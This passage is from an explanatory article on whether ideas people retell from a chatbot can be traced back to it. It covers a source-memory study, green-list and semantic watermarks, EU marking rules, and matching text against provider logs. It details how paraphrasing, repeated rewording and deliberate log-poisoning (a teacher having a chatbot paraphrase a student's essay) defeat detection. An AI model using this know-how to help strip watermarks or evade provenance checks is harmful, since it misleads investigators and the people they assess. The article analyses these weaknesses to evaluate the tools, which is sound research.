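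This can lead her to mistake somebody else's idea for her own, which is called cryptomnesia, or unconscious plagiarism. Earlier experiments had found it among people who brainstormed together. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people make similar mistakes about ideas from a chatbot.

In the study, 184 people in Britain and the United States tackled eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans. For each problem, participants came up with five ideas of one to three keywords, working with a chatbot on half of the problems and alone on the others. When they used the chatbot, they had to copy its text into the answer box and could edit it only by deleting. They then wrote a sentence about each of their 40 ideas, again using the chatbot for half of them. A participant could therefore have produced both an idea and its sentence alone, both with the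 chatbot, or one alone and the other with the chatbot.

About six days later, the participants saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 sentences that were new to them. For each one, they said whether they had worked on it. If they said yes, they also said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI. Fewer than 10% had guessed that the second session would be about remembering their earlier work. The table gives the estimates from the researchers' statistical model.

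| Source of idea | Source of sentence | Remembered working on it | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence | Confidence about the idea (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 97.6% | 92.4% | 91.5% | 85.2 |
| AI | Own | 97.3% | 37.7% | 79.0% | 80.0 |
| Own | AI | 94.7% | 64.0% | 80.0% | 80.3 |
| AI | AI | 87.9% | 79.3% | 89.2% | 78.9 |

The second row matters most here because it covers people who had taken an idea from an AI and put it into their own words. They correctly attributed the idea to the AI 37.7% of the time and claimed it as their own the rest of the time. A coin toss would have been right half the time. People were about as confident when wrong as when right, so asking them if they were sure would not have helped.

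To explain why the mixed cases came out worst, Zindulka and colleagues point out that participants saw their sentences again but not the original keywords, so they had less information when judging the idea. An idea also leaves few sights or sounds to remember and can feel like a person's own thought, especially after they have spent time developing it.

Participants could have produced much the same pattern by working out who had written the sentence and assuming that the idea came from the same source. They would then be right about the idea only when the two sources matched. If some participants did this, part of the high accuracy in the first and last rows is luck rather than memory. This shortcut would fit with how closely people's two answers about an item were linked. The link was so strong that the researchers couldn't reproduce it in a joint model and had to model ideas and sentences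 separately.

Those models are meant to separate memory from guessing. They suggest that when participants recognized an item, they remembered the source of the idea 39% of the time and the source of the sentence 62% of the time. When they had to guess, they tended to credit themselves with ideas and the AI with sentences.

People also claimed to have worked on solutions they had never seen. When shown a new solution to a problem they had worked on, they did this 39% of the time, even though the researchers had made these solutions distinctive by including names such as "AquaClean". People can therefore remember a source they never encountered, as well as forget one they did.

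People in the study put an AI's idea into their own words, which is closer to retelling than machine paraphrase is, but nobody had to retell an argument from memory. They also switched between a chatbot and unaided work 40 times in one session, which is unusually confusing. The resident asked one question on one evening and may well remember doing it. Her friend, even with a perfect memory, could trace the idea only as far as the resident.

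### What would probably reach the newspaper

The general claim that car parks attract traffic is the most likely to survive retelling. It is short, it is the point of the whole argument, and a friend who forgot it could work it out herself. That last reason also makes it poor evidence that the idea came from an AI.

People would probably leave out the warning that the effect varies from town to town. If a third of people mention such a warning each time, as in the experiments with voice messages, the chance that it is still there after two retellings is about one in nine. They would probably leave out the sentence about buses too, because the argument works without it.

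The friend preserved the figure fairly well, saying "nearly three" where many people would have said "several extra trips" or just "more traffic". An investigator could still connect "nearly three" with 2.7, though it fits 2.8 and 2.9 equally well.

The bird table comparison is harder to predict. It is short and funny and conveys the argument in one image, which should help it survive. But none of these experiments followed a comparison through a chain of retellings, and what happened to the ghosts in Bartlett's study is a reason for caution. Someone who half remembered the bird table might write about leaving food out for rats, which makes the same point, and a search for pigeons would miss it.

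The chatbot's role is one of the details most likely to be lost in retelling. The resident may not mention at dinner where she got her argument, and if she does, her friend has little reason to repeat it in a letter to a newspaper. The friend's letter does say "I am told", but many letter-writers would not have indicated that the argument came from someone else.

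## Can a watermark survive restatement in someone's own words?

A watermark can work even if nobody remembers or admits where an argument came from, because the provider can test any later text for it. But most watermarks are in the wording of the chatbot's answer, which someone who only heard the argument retold never saw.

### Counting green tokens

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the best-known design, the green list, in 2023. Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder (2026), in *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings*, describe how it works. Each time the model is about to pick a token, a program takes three steps:

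1. It combines a secret key with the token or tokens just before this one and feeds the result to a random-number generator.
2. It uses the generator to divide the whole vocabulary into a green list and a red list.
3. It adds a bonus to the score of every green token, and the model then picks a token in the usual way.

Suppose the answer so far runs "each new space brings 2.7". The program might put "extra" on the green list and "additional" on the red one, which makes "extra" more likely. After a different token the lists would be different too, so a reader sees no pattern. Anyone who has the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens:

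$$z = \frac{g - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the text, $g$ is the number of green ones, and $\gamma$ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. An unmarked text should have about $\gamma T$ green tokens. The denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how far the count in unmarked texts typically is from that number. For a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold is $z \approx 2.33$.

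If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, chance would produce about 50 green tokens in the chatbot's 200-token answer. If 120 are green, $z$ is about 11.4, and an unmarked text would practically never score that high. If 14 of the 45 tokens in the friend's passage are green, compared with the 11.25 expected by chance, $z$ is about 0.9. Roughly one in five unmarked passages would score at least that high.

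The letter's shortness is only part of the problem. If the friend had copied 45 tokens of the answer word for word, about 27 would be green and $z$ would be 5.4. Rewording does more damage, partly because each green list depends on the tokens before it. If the program uses the previous $k$ tokens and someone replaces a random share $c$ of all tokens, a position keeps its mark only if its own token and the $k$ before it are all unchanged. The share of positions that do is

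$$(1-c)^{k+1}$$

With $k = 4$, replacing 10% of the tokens leaves 59% of positions intact, and replacing 25% leaves 24%. A smaller $k$ makes the watermark more robust but, as Schäfer and colleagues point out, less secret.

OpenAI's textGrain watermark, released in October 2026, also depends on preceding tokens. Desmarais, in *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.’s New Rules*, reports that at a false positive rate of 1%, its detector detected about 95% of watermarked 400-token passages and 80% of 200-token ones. In a separate evaluation of 400-token passages, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing up to 25% cut it to 17%. Synonym replacement is a mild form of paraphrase, and the letter differs far more from the chatbot's answer than those passages did from their originals.

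The figure of 2.7 may carry little of the watermark even if someone repeats it exactly. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that factual passages offer fewer word choices that can carry a watermark, because often only one word is right. If the figure comes from a study, the chatbot had no other correct number to choose.

In *On the Reliability of Watermarks* (2023), Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that a watermark could survive both human and machine paraphrasing. But paraphrasing diluted the signal, and according to a summary by Adobe Experience League, confident detection sometimes took considerably more text. This partial survival makes sense because a person who rewords a passage is likely to leave some phrases whole, and the tokens inside a long enough phrase keep their green lists.

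A retelling gives the detector much less text than a paraphrase does. At the friend's rate of 14 green tokens in 45, the detector would need about 270 tokens to reach the 1% threshold, which is more than the chatbot's whole answer. The 2023 result therefore covers human paraphrase but doesn't show that a watermark would survive human retelling.

### Putting the mark in the meaning

A semantic watermark depends on what each sentence means. An early design, SemStamp, turns every sentence into an embedding. According to *PMARK* (Huo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the program draws several random directions and notes whether the embedding points towards or away from each one. Three directions, for example, divide the space of possible meanings into eight regions. The program uses the secret key and the previous sentence to decide which regions are permitted for the next sentence. If the model writes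 a sentence that lands outside those regions, the program discards it and has the model try again.

If "You don't get rid of pigeons by putting out a bigger bird table" is in a permitted region, then "Nobody ever drove off pigeons with a larger bird table" probably is too, although the two sentences share few words. The detector counts the sentences in permitted regions and can use the same formula for $z$, with sentences in place of tokens.

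But a text has far fewer sentences than tokens. The friend's passage has three. If a quarter of the regions are permitted, three unwatermarked sentences will all fall in permitted regions one time in 64, so the passage couldn't meet a false positive rate of 1% even if all her sentences kept their mark. The method is also wasteful. In tests by Huo and colleagues, SemStamp generated about 99 tokens for every one it kept.

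k-SemStamp changes how the program divides the space. It sorts example sentences into clusters of similar meaning and uses those clusters as the regions, which its designers say makes the mark more robust and saves discarded sentences. The drawback is that the examples have to suit the subject. When Schäfer and colleagues tried it, 2.1% of sentences still had no acceptable version after 100 attempts, and the program used the last one anyway.

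PMark, proposed by Huo and colleagues, gets more evidence from each sentence. The model writes 64 candidates for the sentence, and the program ranks them by how closely they align with a secret direction, then keeps the upper or lower half depending on a secret bit. It repeats this with three more directions, cutting the candidates to 32, 16, 8 and then 4, and picks one of the four at random. Each sentence therefore carries four bits of evidence. Averaged over all possible keys, the watermark does not change how likely the model is to write any given sentence.

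PMark's more accurate version has to rerun the model from the original prompt to find the halfway points again, and an investigator who has only a newspaper letter doesn't know the prompt. A simpler version assumes the halfway point is always zero, so it can test a text without the prompt.

### When sentences merge

People don't retell things sentence by sentence, and neither do machines that rewrite whole passages. In *AliMark*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-3.5 paraphrase 500 texts, and most of the paraphrases had a different number of sentences from the original. This weakens SemStamp in two ways, because a merged sentence may land in a different region and also changes which regions are permitted for the next sentence. On passages from books, SemStamp's true positive rate fell from 91% to 22% after this paraphrasing, at a false positive rate of 5%.

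AliMark removes the dependence on the previous sentence. The key supplies one long sequence of bits, divided into blocks of eight in the best-performing setup. The model writes 64 candidates for each sentence, and the program keeps one that best matches the next block. To test a text, the detector also tries joining each pair of neighbouring sentences and splitting each sentence in two, one change at a time. It then finds the version that best fits the secret sequence, allowing for missing and extra sentences. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the detector can't undo several merges and splits at once.

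Gumma, Majumdar and Poria (2026), in *SEMFIELD*, do without a sequence. Their key supplies a single direction $\omega$, and the program adds up the embeddings of all the sentences so far to get a total, $A$. From 64 candidates, it keeps the one that makes the total point most nearly along $\omega$. The detector computes

$$Z = \frac{\omega \cdot A}{\lVert A \rVert}$$

where $\lVert A \rVert$ is the length of $A$. For a text written without the key, $Z$ behaves like the $z$ of the green-list test. The order of the sentences makes no difference to a sum, so shuffling them leaves the score unchanged.

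In their hardest test, Gumma and colleagues told a much larger model to rewrite whole documents, keeping the meaning but avoiding the original words where it could. The table compares this rewrite with the GPT-3.5 paraphrases in the AliMark and PMark papers. All figures are true positive rates at a 1% false positive rate. The watermarks were applied to a small model, OPT-1.3B, as it continued texts from a large web collection. SynthID-Text is a token watermark from Google DeepMind.

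| Watermark | Unchanged text (SemField paper) | Full rewrite (SemField paper) | GPT-3.5 paraphrase (AliMark paper) | GPT-3.5 paraphrase (PMark paper) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 99.8% | 4.2% | 0.2% | 51.4% |
| SynthID-Text | 100% | 7.8% | 3.4% | 6.4% |
| SemStamp | 99.6% | 13.2% | 12.7% | 73.5% |
| k-SemStamp | 92.6% | 3.4% | 0.3% | 62.9% |
| PMark | 99.4% | 13.6% | 26.4% | 92.6–97.8% |
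| AliMark | 99.4% | 48.0% | 36.0% | not tested |
| SemField | 97.4% | 69.4% | not tested | not tested |

The results in the last two columns differ widely for the same watermarks, even though both teams used GPT-3.5. Huo and colleagues class their paraphrasing as a sentence-level attack, whereas Li and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite whole texts, which may explain much of the gap. If so, PMark's figures above 90% apply to rewording that mostly keeps the sentence structure, and the lower figures better indicate what happens when sentences merge.

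Each team's method also came first in its own test. AliMark has at least held up when others tested it, while SemField's figures come only from its designers. Still, the progress on full rewrites seems real. AliMark did better on the book passages, catching 60.2% of GPT-3.5's paraphrases, and did nearly as well against DIPPER, a model built for paraphrasing.

These tests all used machine paraphrase. None of the four papers reports a test in which a person read a watermarked text and retold it from memory, or even reworded it with the text in front of them.

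Gumma and colleagues did test missing content, which is closer to a retelling. When they deleted 80% of a text's sentences at random, SemField still detected 71.8–80.6% of the texts, depending on the model. But they left the remaining sentences unchanged. The friend dropped some of the chatbot's points and reworded the others, and these tests don't show what happens when someone does both.

### If only one claim survives

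Suppose a listener remembers and repeats only that car parks attract traffic. Detection can be reliable on a long text because it combines weak evidence from many sentences, but here there is only one. If SemStamp permits a quarter of its regions, a sentence without a watermark falls in a permitted region by chance one time in four. With PMark, such a sentence matches all four bits by chance one time in 16.

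AliMark looks more promising because an innocent sentence has only a 1 in 256 chance of matching all eight bits, but the 64 candidates usually don't include a perfect match either. If the bits behave like coin tosses, the best candidate will typically match seven, and an innocent sentence matches seven or more about 3.5% of the time. The detector also has to try every position the sentence could have had in the original answer. If the answer had five sentences, an innocent sentence has about a 16% chance of matching at least one position that well.

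A rough calculation for SemField gives a similar result. The candidates for a sentence are all about the same thing, so choosing among them can raise the score only so much. If their embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.5 to one another, the best of 64 will score about 1.7 on average, below the 2.33 needed for a false positive rate of 1%.

A semantic watermark survives rewording because it depends on meaning, so someone who thinks of the same claim independently gets nearly the same embedding and probably the same verdict. More bits per sentence would not solve this. The 1% false positive rate is an average over texts on many subjects. For one-sentence letters saying that car parks attract traffic, the rate could be close to zero with one key and far above 1% with another. Testing letters from 2015 would reveal the rate for a given key, but it wouldn't help distinguish today's writers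 who got the idea from an AI system from those who thought of it themselves.

The bird table comparison is rare enough to be better evidence, but an investigator could use its rarity without any watermark.

### Could many retellings be pooled?

A hundred letters together may carry enough of the watermark to detect, even if one letter carries too little. For a green-list watermark, $z$ grows with the square root of the amount of text, so if every letter has 14 green tokens in 45, $z$ is about 2.3 for six letters and about 9.5 for a hundred.

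That assumes all the letters derive from the chatbot, which is what the investigator is trying to find out. If only one in ten does, the average excess of green tokens is a tenth as large, and reaching the same $z$ requires a hundred times as many letters, or about 600. It also assumes that different letters keep different phrases from the chatbot. If the only phrase they all keep is "bigger bird table", pooling them means counting the same few tokens again for each letter.

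Repetition also fails to strengthen semantic watermarks. Gumma and colleagues show that repeating a sentence leaves SemField's score unchanged, because the detector divides the total by its length, which grows with each repetition. A hundred retellings of one proposition are nearly the same as a hundred copies of one sentence. Pooling them would average out the differences in wording, but the score could hardly exceed that of the original sentence, about 1.7 in the calculation above. Pooling would help more if one person kept the sentence about buses and another kept the warning, but people in the retelling experiments tended to drop that kind of detail.

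Pooling texts is more likely to work when many people have asked the same chatbot their own questions. The chatbot's answers differ in wording but share a watermark key, so each surviving fragment is separate evidence. A researcher could compare this year's letters about parking with letters from before ChatGPT. An excess of green tokens in the new letters would suggest that the chatbot's wording had spread.

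An excess of green tokens in the pooled text wouldn't show that people had retold anything. One person who pasted in the whole 200-token answer would add 70 more green tokens than expected by chance, about as many as 25 letters like the friend's. The researcher would have to remove pasted text before drawing any conclusion about retelling. Pooling might still be useful for studying populations, but none of the watermark papers discussed here tests it on retellings.

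### What European law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to mark the text their systems generate so that machines can detect it. A later law, the AI Omnibus, gives providers until 2 December 2026 to comply for systems that were on the market before 2 August (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026).

On 10 June 2026, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out ways to comply. It calls for watermarks in free-form text above 200 tokens. The car-park answer is right at that limit, so a slightly shorter one could go out without a watermark. The Code makes fingerprinting (storing a compact signature of each output) and logging optional, although a log might do more to trace a retelling.

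It is unclear how much rewording a watermark must withstand. A European Commission (2026) study of text-marking techniques defines robustness to include resilience to editing, but the law firm Desmarais reports that there is no clear legal benchmark. According to DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, the Commission's July guidelines on Article 50 aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

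### What providers use

The watermarks that the big providers have adopted work on tokens. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, and InfoQ (2026) reports that Google has built SynthID into the systems that run Gemini. Where the model would otherwise pick at random among suitable words, Anthropic's version uses the key and the few preceding words to choose one. It does not add a bonus to words on a green list.

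In August, OpenAI's watermarking still focused mainly on images and audio, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). By early October, it had a text watermark called textGrain. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that developers could already opt in and that OpenAI would start marking ChatGPT's text in the EU within weeks. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

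Developers probably choose token watermarks partly because they require less computation. Anthropic says its watermark needs no extra tokens, while AliMark and SemField, as tested, have the model write 64 candidates for each sentence in the final text.

The adopted watermarks probably wouldn't lead from the letter to the chatbot. Anthropic acknowledges that a complete rewrite removes its mark and that detection works poorly on short texts. Each provider has its own key, so the newspaper would have to ask them one by one, and access is limited. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a private preview for regulators, news media, researchers and certain other organizations. Even a match would only suggest that Claude was involved, because the mark doesn't identify a user or a conversation.

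A watermark match can also mislead people about where an idea came from. Anthropic warns that a text can carry the mark when its ideas came from somewhere else, because people use Claude to proofread, translate or summarize.

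## Can a retold idea be matched to a provider's stored conversations?

An output log has an advantage over a watermark because it holds the chatbot's whole answer, which stays intact no matter how the resident or her friend later changed the argument. Log matching means searching such a log for an answer close in meaning to a given text. The newspaper would send the friend's three sentences to the provider, which would look for something similar among the answers its chatbot has given to everybody.

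Krishna, Song and colleagues proposed this method in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023) and tested it on logs of up to 15 million outputs. They wanted to catch people who disguise a chatbot's text by running it through a second program, so they tested machine paraphrases of whole passages, not passages that people had retold from memory.

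### Searching everything the model has written

The provider stores every output $y_1, \dots, y_N$ and has an encoder turn each one into an embedding $\mathbf{y}_i$. When somebody submits a text $y'$, the program encodes that too, computes its cosine similarity to every stored output and keeps the highest value:

$$\text{score} = \max_{i \in \{1,\dots,N\}} \frac{\mathbf{y}' \cdot \mathbf{y}_i}{\lVert \mathbf{y}' \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{y}_i \rVert}$$

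If the score is above a threshold $T$, the program flags the text as the model's. A word-for-word copy scores 1, and a paraphrase usually scores less.

Krishna and colleagues tried two ways of searching. P-SP is an encoder trained on paraphrases. It gives an average similarity of 0.76 to two human translations of the same paragraph, and only 0.09 to random paragraphs from the same book. BM25 is a much older search-engine formula that looks for shared words and gives rare ones more weight. After BM25 has picked the best candidate from the log, a simple overlap score decides whether it is close enough:

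$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{shared words}}{\text{words in the text} + \text{words in the stored output}}$$

To get good paraphrases for testing the search, the researchers built a program called DIPPER and trained it on 6.3 million pairs of passages from different English translations of the same foreign novels. DIPPER rewrites several sentences at once, and the user can set how many words it changes and how much it reorders. Three English teachers and editors compared 60 of its paraphrases with the originals, and 81% of their ratings were "nearly" or "approximately" equivalent. This fell to 70% with the setting that changed the most words.

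The next table shows detection results for 300-token answers that DIPPER rewrote at its strongest settings. The answers came from GPT2-XL, a small and now very old model. The log held 3,000 answers, and each method had a false positive rate of 1%.

| Method | Unchanged answers detected | Paraphrased answers detected |
|---|---|---|
| Green-list watermark | 100% | 55.8% |
| DetectGPT, a statistical detector | 74.9% | 7.6% |
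| OpenAI's classifier, withdrawn in 2023 | 59.2% | 32.7% |
| Log matching with P-SP | 100% | 87.7% |
| Log matching with BM25 | 100% | 97.8% |

The human texts in this test were people's independent answers to the same questions. That makes the result more impressive, though two writers' answers can easily differ within 300 tokens.

Counting words worked better than comparing meanings, which is a little surprising. The gap widened when the log also contained two other models' answers to the same questions, with BM25 at 95.2% and P-SP at 75.4%. BM25 probably did better because DIPPER keeps most names, numbers and technical terms, which are the rare words that BM25 weights most heavily. People tend to lose those words when they retell something, so the car-park letter may be harder to trace.

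Krishna and colleagues ran a more realistic test on two logs of 15 million outputs each, one in the style of old books and the other in the style of Wikipedia. BM25 detected 97.3% of the paraphrased book passages and 80.4% of the Wikipedia ones, again at a false positive rate of 1%, which they say is probably still too high in practice.

### Why a short retelling scores badly

All those queries were at least 50 tokens long. When Krishna and colleagues shortened the paraphrases and searched a log of 2 million outputs, BM25 detected fewer than 25% of the 20-token ones. The detection rate rose steeply with length and began to level off at about 50 tokens.

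At 45 tokens, the friend's passage may seem to be nearly long enough. But the shortened queries in that test were the beginnings of longer paraphrases, so each sentence still corresponded to a sentence or two in the original. The friend condensed an entire answer into three sentences, and the overlap score penalizes her for everything she left out. Her passage has 38 words and the chatbot's answer about 150. Even if every one of her words were also in the answer, the score could not exceed

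$$\frac{2 \times 38}{38 + 150} \approx 0.40$$

A provider could fix this by storing each sentence of an answer separately and comparing the letter's sentences with those. This would suit retold ideas better, but the log would have many more entries, with very little text in each, which makes accidental matches much more common.

### Five rounds of paraphrase

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) describe the main published attack on log matching in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* They used DIPPER to paraphrase news-style passages of about 300 tokens repeatedly, with each round rewording the previous round's output. Log matching detected almost all of the passages after one round, but its accuracy fell below about 60% after five.

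This could mean that the search missed a text whose meaning was unchanged, or that the meaning had changed by the fifth round. Krishna and colleagues had considered repeated paraphrasing as an attack and expected it to cause "excessive semantic drift".

Sadasivan and colleagues tested in two ways whether paraphrases kept the original content, and the results differed somewhat. Human raters gave 70% of first-round paraphrases one of the top two scores for preserving content, but only 61% of fifth-round ones. In the other test, a language model answered questions about reference passages. It got 97% right using the original passages and 95.5% right using versions paraphrased five times. So the paraphrases seem to have kept the facts needed to answer questions while losing other things, such as emphasis or the relation between two points. The search probably caused some of the missed matches,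 and lost content probably caused others.

Which explanation is right matters less for retelling. A search that works only when the meaning stays the same may detect paraphrases well, but people change the meaning when they retell something. A tracing method has to find the chatbot's answer even though the warning is missing from the letter and 2.7 has become "nearly three".

### A billion answers

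A larger log is more likely to contain the right answer, and also more likely to contain a wrong one that looks right. Suppose that each stored output unrelated to the letter has a probability $p$ of matching it by chance. If the outputs are independent, the probability that at least one of $N$ matches is

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

If $p$ is one in a billion, the probability of at least one chance match is about 1% in a log of 10 million outputs and about 63% in a log of a billion. Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that ChatGPT had about 2 billion visits a month. If each visit produced one answer, the probability for a single month's log would be 86%.

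The provider can respond by raising the threshold, but it will then miss more real matches. In tests that held the false positive rate at 1%, detection fell as the log grew from 1 million to 15 million outputs, from 98.3% to 97.3% on the book text and from 90.0% to 80.4% on the Wikipedia text. If detection on the Wikipedia text kept falling at the same rate per tenfold increase in the log, it would be about 64% at 1.5 billion outputs. This is a crude extrapolation from two points, and the passages tested were much longer than the letter.

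Krishna and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that long texts rarely coincide because every further sentence is another chance to diverge. Suppose an unrelated answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a match for any given sentence of a letter. If matches are independent, the chance that it contains matches for three given sentences is one in a billion. But if only one sentence of the chatbot's answer survives the retelling, a log of a billion answers will contain about a million chance matches for it.

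The assumption of independence is wrong because thousands of people ask chatbots about parking and get similar answers, so chance matches come in clumps. Even if a letter matches one answer in a billion on average, some letters may match none and others 10,000. Clumping makes it less likely that a letter picked at random has any false match. But the letters people want to trace are usually about something many people are discussing, and for those the formula is probably too optimistic.

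The storage and time needed for a search are a much smaller problem. Krishna and colleagues estimated that a month of ChatGPT's answers would take up about 5 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard disk, and that a laptop could search them in 130 seconds.

They also suggest limiting the search by date. For example, a teacher could search only outputs from the weeks when students were writing an essay. If the provider searched only the 20,000 answers it gave to people in the resident's town in the two weeks before the letter, and each had a one-in-a-billion chance of matching by accident, the chance of any accidental match would be about 0.002%. This is by far the most effective way to reduce $N$. But somebody has to know where and when to look, and the search will miss the source if the resident asked her question in the spring or got the argument from a cousin in another town.

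### Matching a claim instead of a passage

Fact-checkers face a similar problem when a false claim keeps coming back in new words and they want to know whether a colleague has already checked it. Research on this problem, known as claim matching, compares one claim with another and starts from posts that people wrote themselves, so it is closer to human retelling than the tests with DIPPER are.

Peng, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 7*, report on a competition in which 31 teams matched social media posts to claims from earlier fact-checks. One German post says that a turnout below 50% would invalidate the "occupier statute" under which, supposedly, foreign powers administer the country. The correct match is the claim "Germany is an occupied country", which shares almost no words with the post. Each system could return ten candidates per post. When post and claim were in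 the same language, the best system included a correct claim for 96.0% of posts. For English posts, which it had to match against 145,287 claims, the figure was 91.6%. When the languages could differ, the best result was 85.9%.

In the English part of the competition, BM25 succeeded for 75.0% of posts and E5-Large, an off-the-shelf embedding model, for 81.8%. Krishna and colleagues found the opposite order with DIPPER. The embedding models differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they fit the idea that people's own wording leaves fewer of the original words for a word search to match. Ramponi, Rovera and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual vs Crosslingual Retrieval of Fact-Checked Claims*, got their best results by having a language model reorder the candidates.

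Scores above 90% don't show that the problem of short texts is solved, because the competition set an easier task. Every post had at least one correct match, so a system never had to decide that there was none. The scoring counted a correct claim anywhere among the ten candidates, and there was no false positive rate. An investigator with one letter needs to know whether the top result is the source or just the closest text in the log. A matching fact-check also expresses the same claim as the post without being its source, and a letter can match a chatbot conversation in the same way if the writer and the chatbot reached the idea independently.

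A competition held this year comes closer to tracing, because it involves a real source whose findings somebody has restated informally. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026) describes the task: systems get a post that mentions a scientific paper without linking to it, such as "Stanford study shows that vaccines don't work", and must find the paper. The systems had to choose from only 10,000 papers.

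The winning system, described in *Claim2Source at CheckThat! 2026* (Schreieder, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026), scored 0.76 on a scale that gives 1 for ranking the right paper first, 1/2 for second place and so on, and nothing below fifth. The system in *SciClaimSeekers at CheckThat! 2026* (Rashid, Baniya and colleagues, 2026) came 11th of 37 in English. It ranked the right paper first for 58% of posts and in the top five for 74%. BM25 alone ranked it first for 45%.

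With human restatements and only 10,000 possible sources, a decent system picked the wrong source about 40% of the time. A chatbot's log could be 100,000 times larger. The posts were also easier to match than the friend's letter in one respect, because they referred to a particular study. The winning team gave its system the papers' authors and journals so it could use such hints. The letter's "I am told" is also a hint, but it doesn't narrow down the log.

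Both teams used a design that would suit log matching. A fast search picks out a few dozen candidates, and a language model then compares each one with the post to judge whether they match. In the winning system, a final step checks which candidate supports the claim, because two papers on the same topic can report different results. An investigator could likewise have a model check whether a stored answer contains anything like "nearly three extra trips". Rashid and colleagues' system took about 11 hours to judge 50 papers for each of 6,076 posts, so checking one letter would add very little work.

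### Edits that people make

A retold claim can also change in ways a general paraphrase test doesn't cover. In *When Claims Evolve*, Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) list edits that fact-checkers have seen, such as swapping one university's name for another or rewriting a claim in dialect. They had GPT-4o make these edits to claims and measured how well various search methods still found the right fact-checks.

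On one of Magomere and colleagues' two collections, asking the model simply to rewrite the claim lowered BM25's score by less than one point out of 100, and several embedding models even improved. Replacing all the names in a claim lowered BM25's score by 12.4 points, and spelling errors and slang lowered it by about 15. Some older embedding models lost more than 20 points when the claim was negated, while the scores of the newest and largest models barely changed with most of the edits. The researchers also found that a second stage of careful reading could not fully make up for a poor first search, because it covers only the fact-checks that the first search found.

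GPT-4o made the edits, so this isn't evidence about human retelling either. But it does suggest that machine paraphrase is one of the milder changes to a claim, and that methods that work on paraphrased claims may still fail when someone replaces the bird table with a plate of leftovers for rats.

Fact-checkers want a claim and its denial to match, because the same fact-check covers both, but such matches create another difficulty for tracing. A search could link the chatbot's answer to a letter insisting that car parks do *not* attract traffic. The writer may have been arguing with the chatbot's claim, or may never have heard of it.

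An investigator would do better to search for a combination of propositions than for any single one. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10,000 logged answers include the claim that car parks attract traffic, 100 of those also include the figure of 2.7, and one of the 100 includes pigeons and a bird table. That answer would be a very good candidate. If the friend had left out the figure and the pigeons, as many people would, the investigator would have 10,000 candidates and no way to choose between them.

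### What a match proves

If the provider does find the answer with the pigeons, the match proves that its model wrote something very like the letter's argument for a particular account at a particular time. The friend may still have got the argument somewhere else.

The date can at least rule a source out. If the chatbot gave its answer a week after the letter appeared, the letter can't have come from that answer and may instead have influenced it. Sadasivan and colleagues describe how a malicious teacher could exploit this by asking a chatbot to paraphrase a student's essay. The provider stores the paraphrase, and the student's own essay then matches the log. In their tests, this worked every time. The same thing can happen innocently, for example if the friend wrote her letter unaided and asked a chatbot to tidy it up before she sent it.

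An investigator who can see the prompt can usually tell these cases apart, because if the user's question already mentions the pigeons, the user introduced them. Krishna and colleagues recommend searching prompts and outputs together, though their aim is to catch people who have a chatbot write a text in small pieces.

They also warn that a model may recite famous texts from its training data. The Gettysburg Address, for example, would match the log of any chatbot that had quoted it. They suggest searching the training data as well and treating a text found in both places as probably human. For a retold idea, that search would have to find an earlier source in different words, and searching so much text would again produce chance matches.

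The answer with the pigeons is in the resident's account. The friend who wrote the letter has never used a chatbot, so a search for her conversations would find nothing. Somebody would have to establish that the two women know each other, that they had dinner after the chatbot gave its answer and before the friend wrote her letter, and that they talked about the car park. Each fact makes this route more plausible, but how much more depends on how likely the same evidence would be if the friend had got the idea elsewhere. If 40 other people in the town received similar answers that week, the friend may know several of them and could have heard the idea from one of them.

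With all of that, the log would show her exposure about as well as anything could, but it still couldn't show dependence or origination.

Krishna and colleagues propose that providers protect users' privacy by letting only trusted people, such as teachers, run the search and by telling them only whether the text matched. A reported match may be enough to raise a question about a long essay, but it is nearly useless for a retold idea, because the searcher needs the date, the prompt and the account to distinguish a source from a coincidence.

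### Conversations outside the log

A search can find nothing for many reasons. For example, the resident may have used another company's chatbot, whose answers are in a separate log. Searching every provider's log would help, but it would also increase $N$ and therefore the number of accidental matches.

A provider may have no log of the conversation, because anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its numerical parameters) and run it on their own computer. Krishna and colleagues point out that watermarking has a similar weakness, since people who run such a model can generate text without the watermark.

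Providers also delete conversations. In 2023, according to Krishna and colleagues, OpenAI kept conversations for at least 30 days even if a user had opted out of having them saved. How long a provider keeps a conversation today depends on its policies, the user's settings and sometimes a court order. An idea can easily take longer than a month to get from a chatbot through two people to a newspaper, so the newspaper might print the comparison with the pigeons after the only record of its source has been deleted.

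No log contains the dinner conversation. Most retelling happens in speech, so a provider may have a record of the first conversation and a newspaper may print the final version, but usually nobody records the conversations in between. If the idea had passed through five people instead of two, the investigator would have the same two texts but would be much less likely to work out how one led to the other.

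### When investigators start from the account

Providers sometimes connect public posts with their own logs. In its June 2025 threat report, OpenAI described a network of accounts, probably run from China, that had used ChatGPT to write short comments on political subjects. OpenAI's investigators found the comments on TikTok, X, Reddit and Facebook. The network had often generated both a post and the replies to it.

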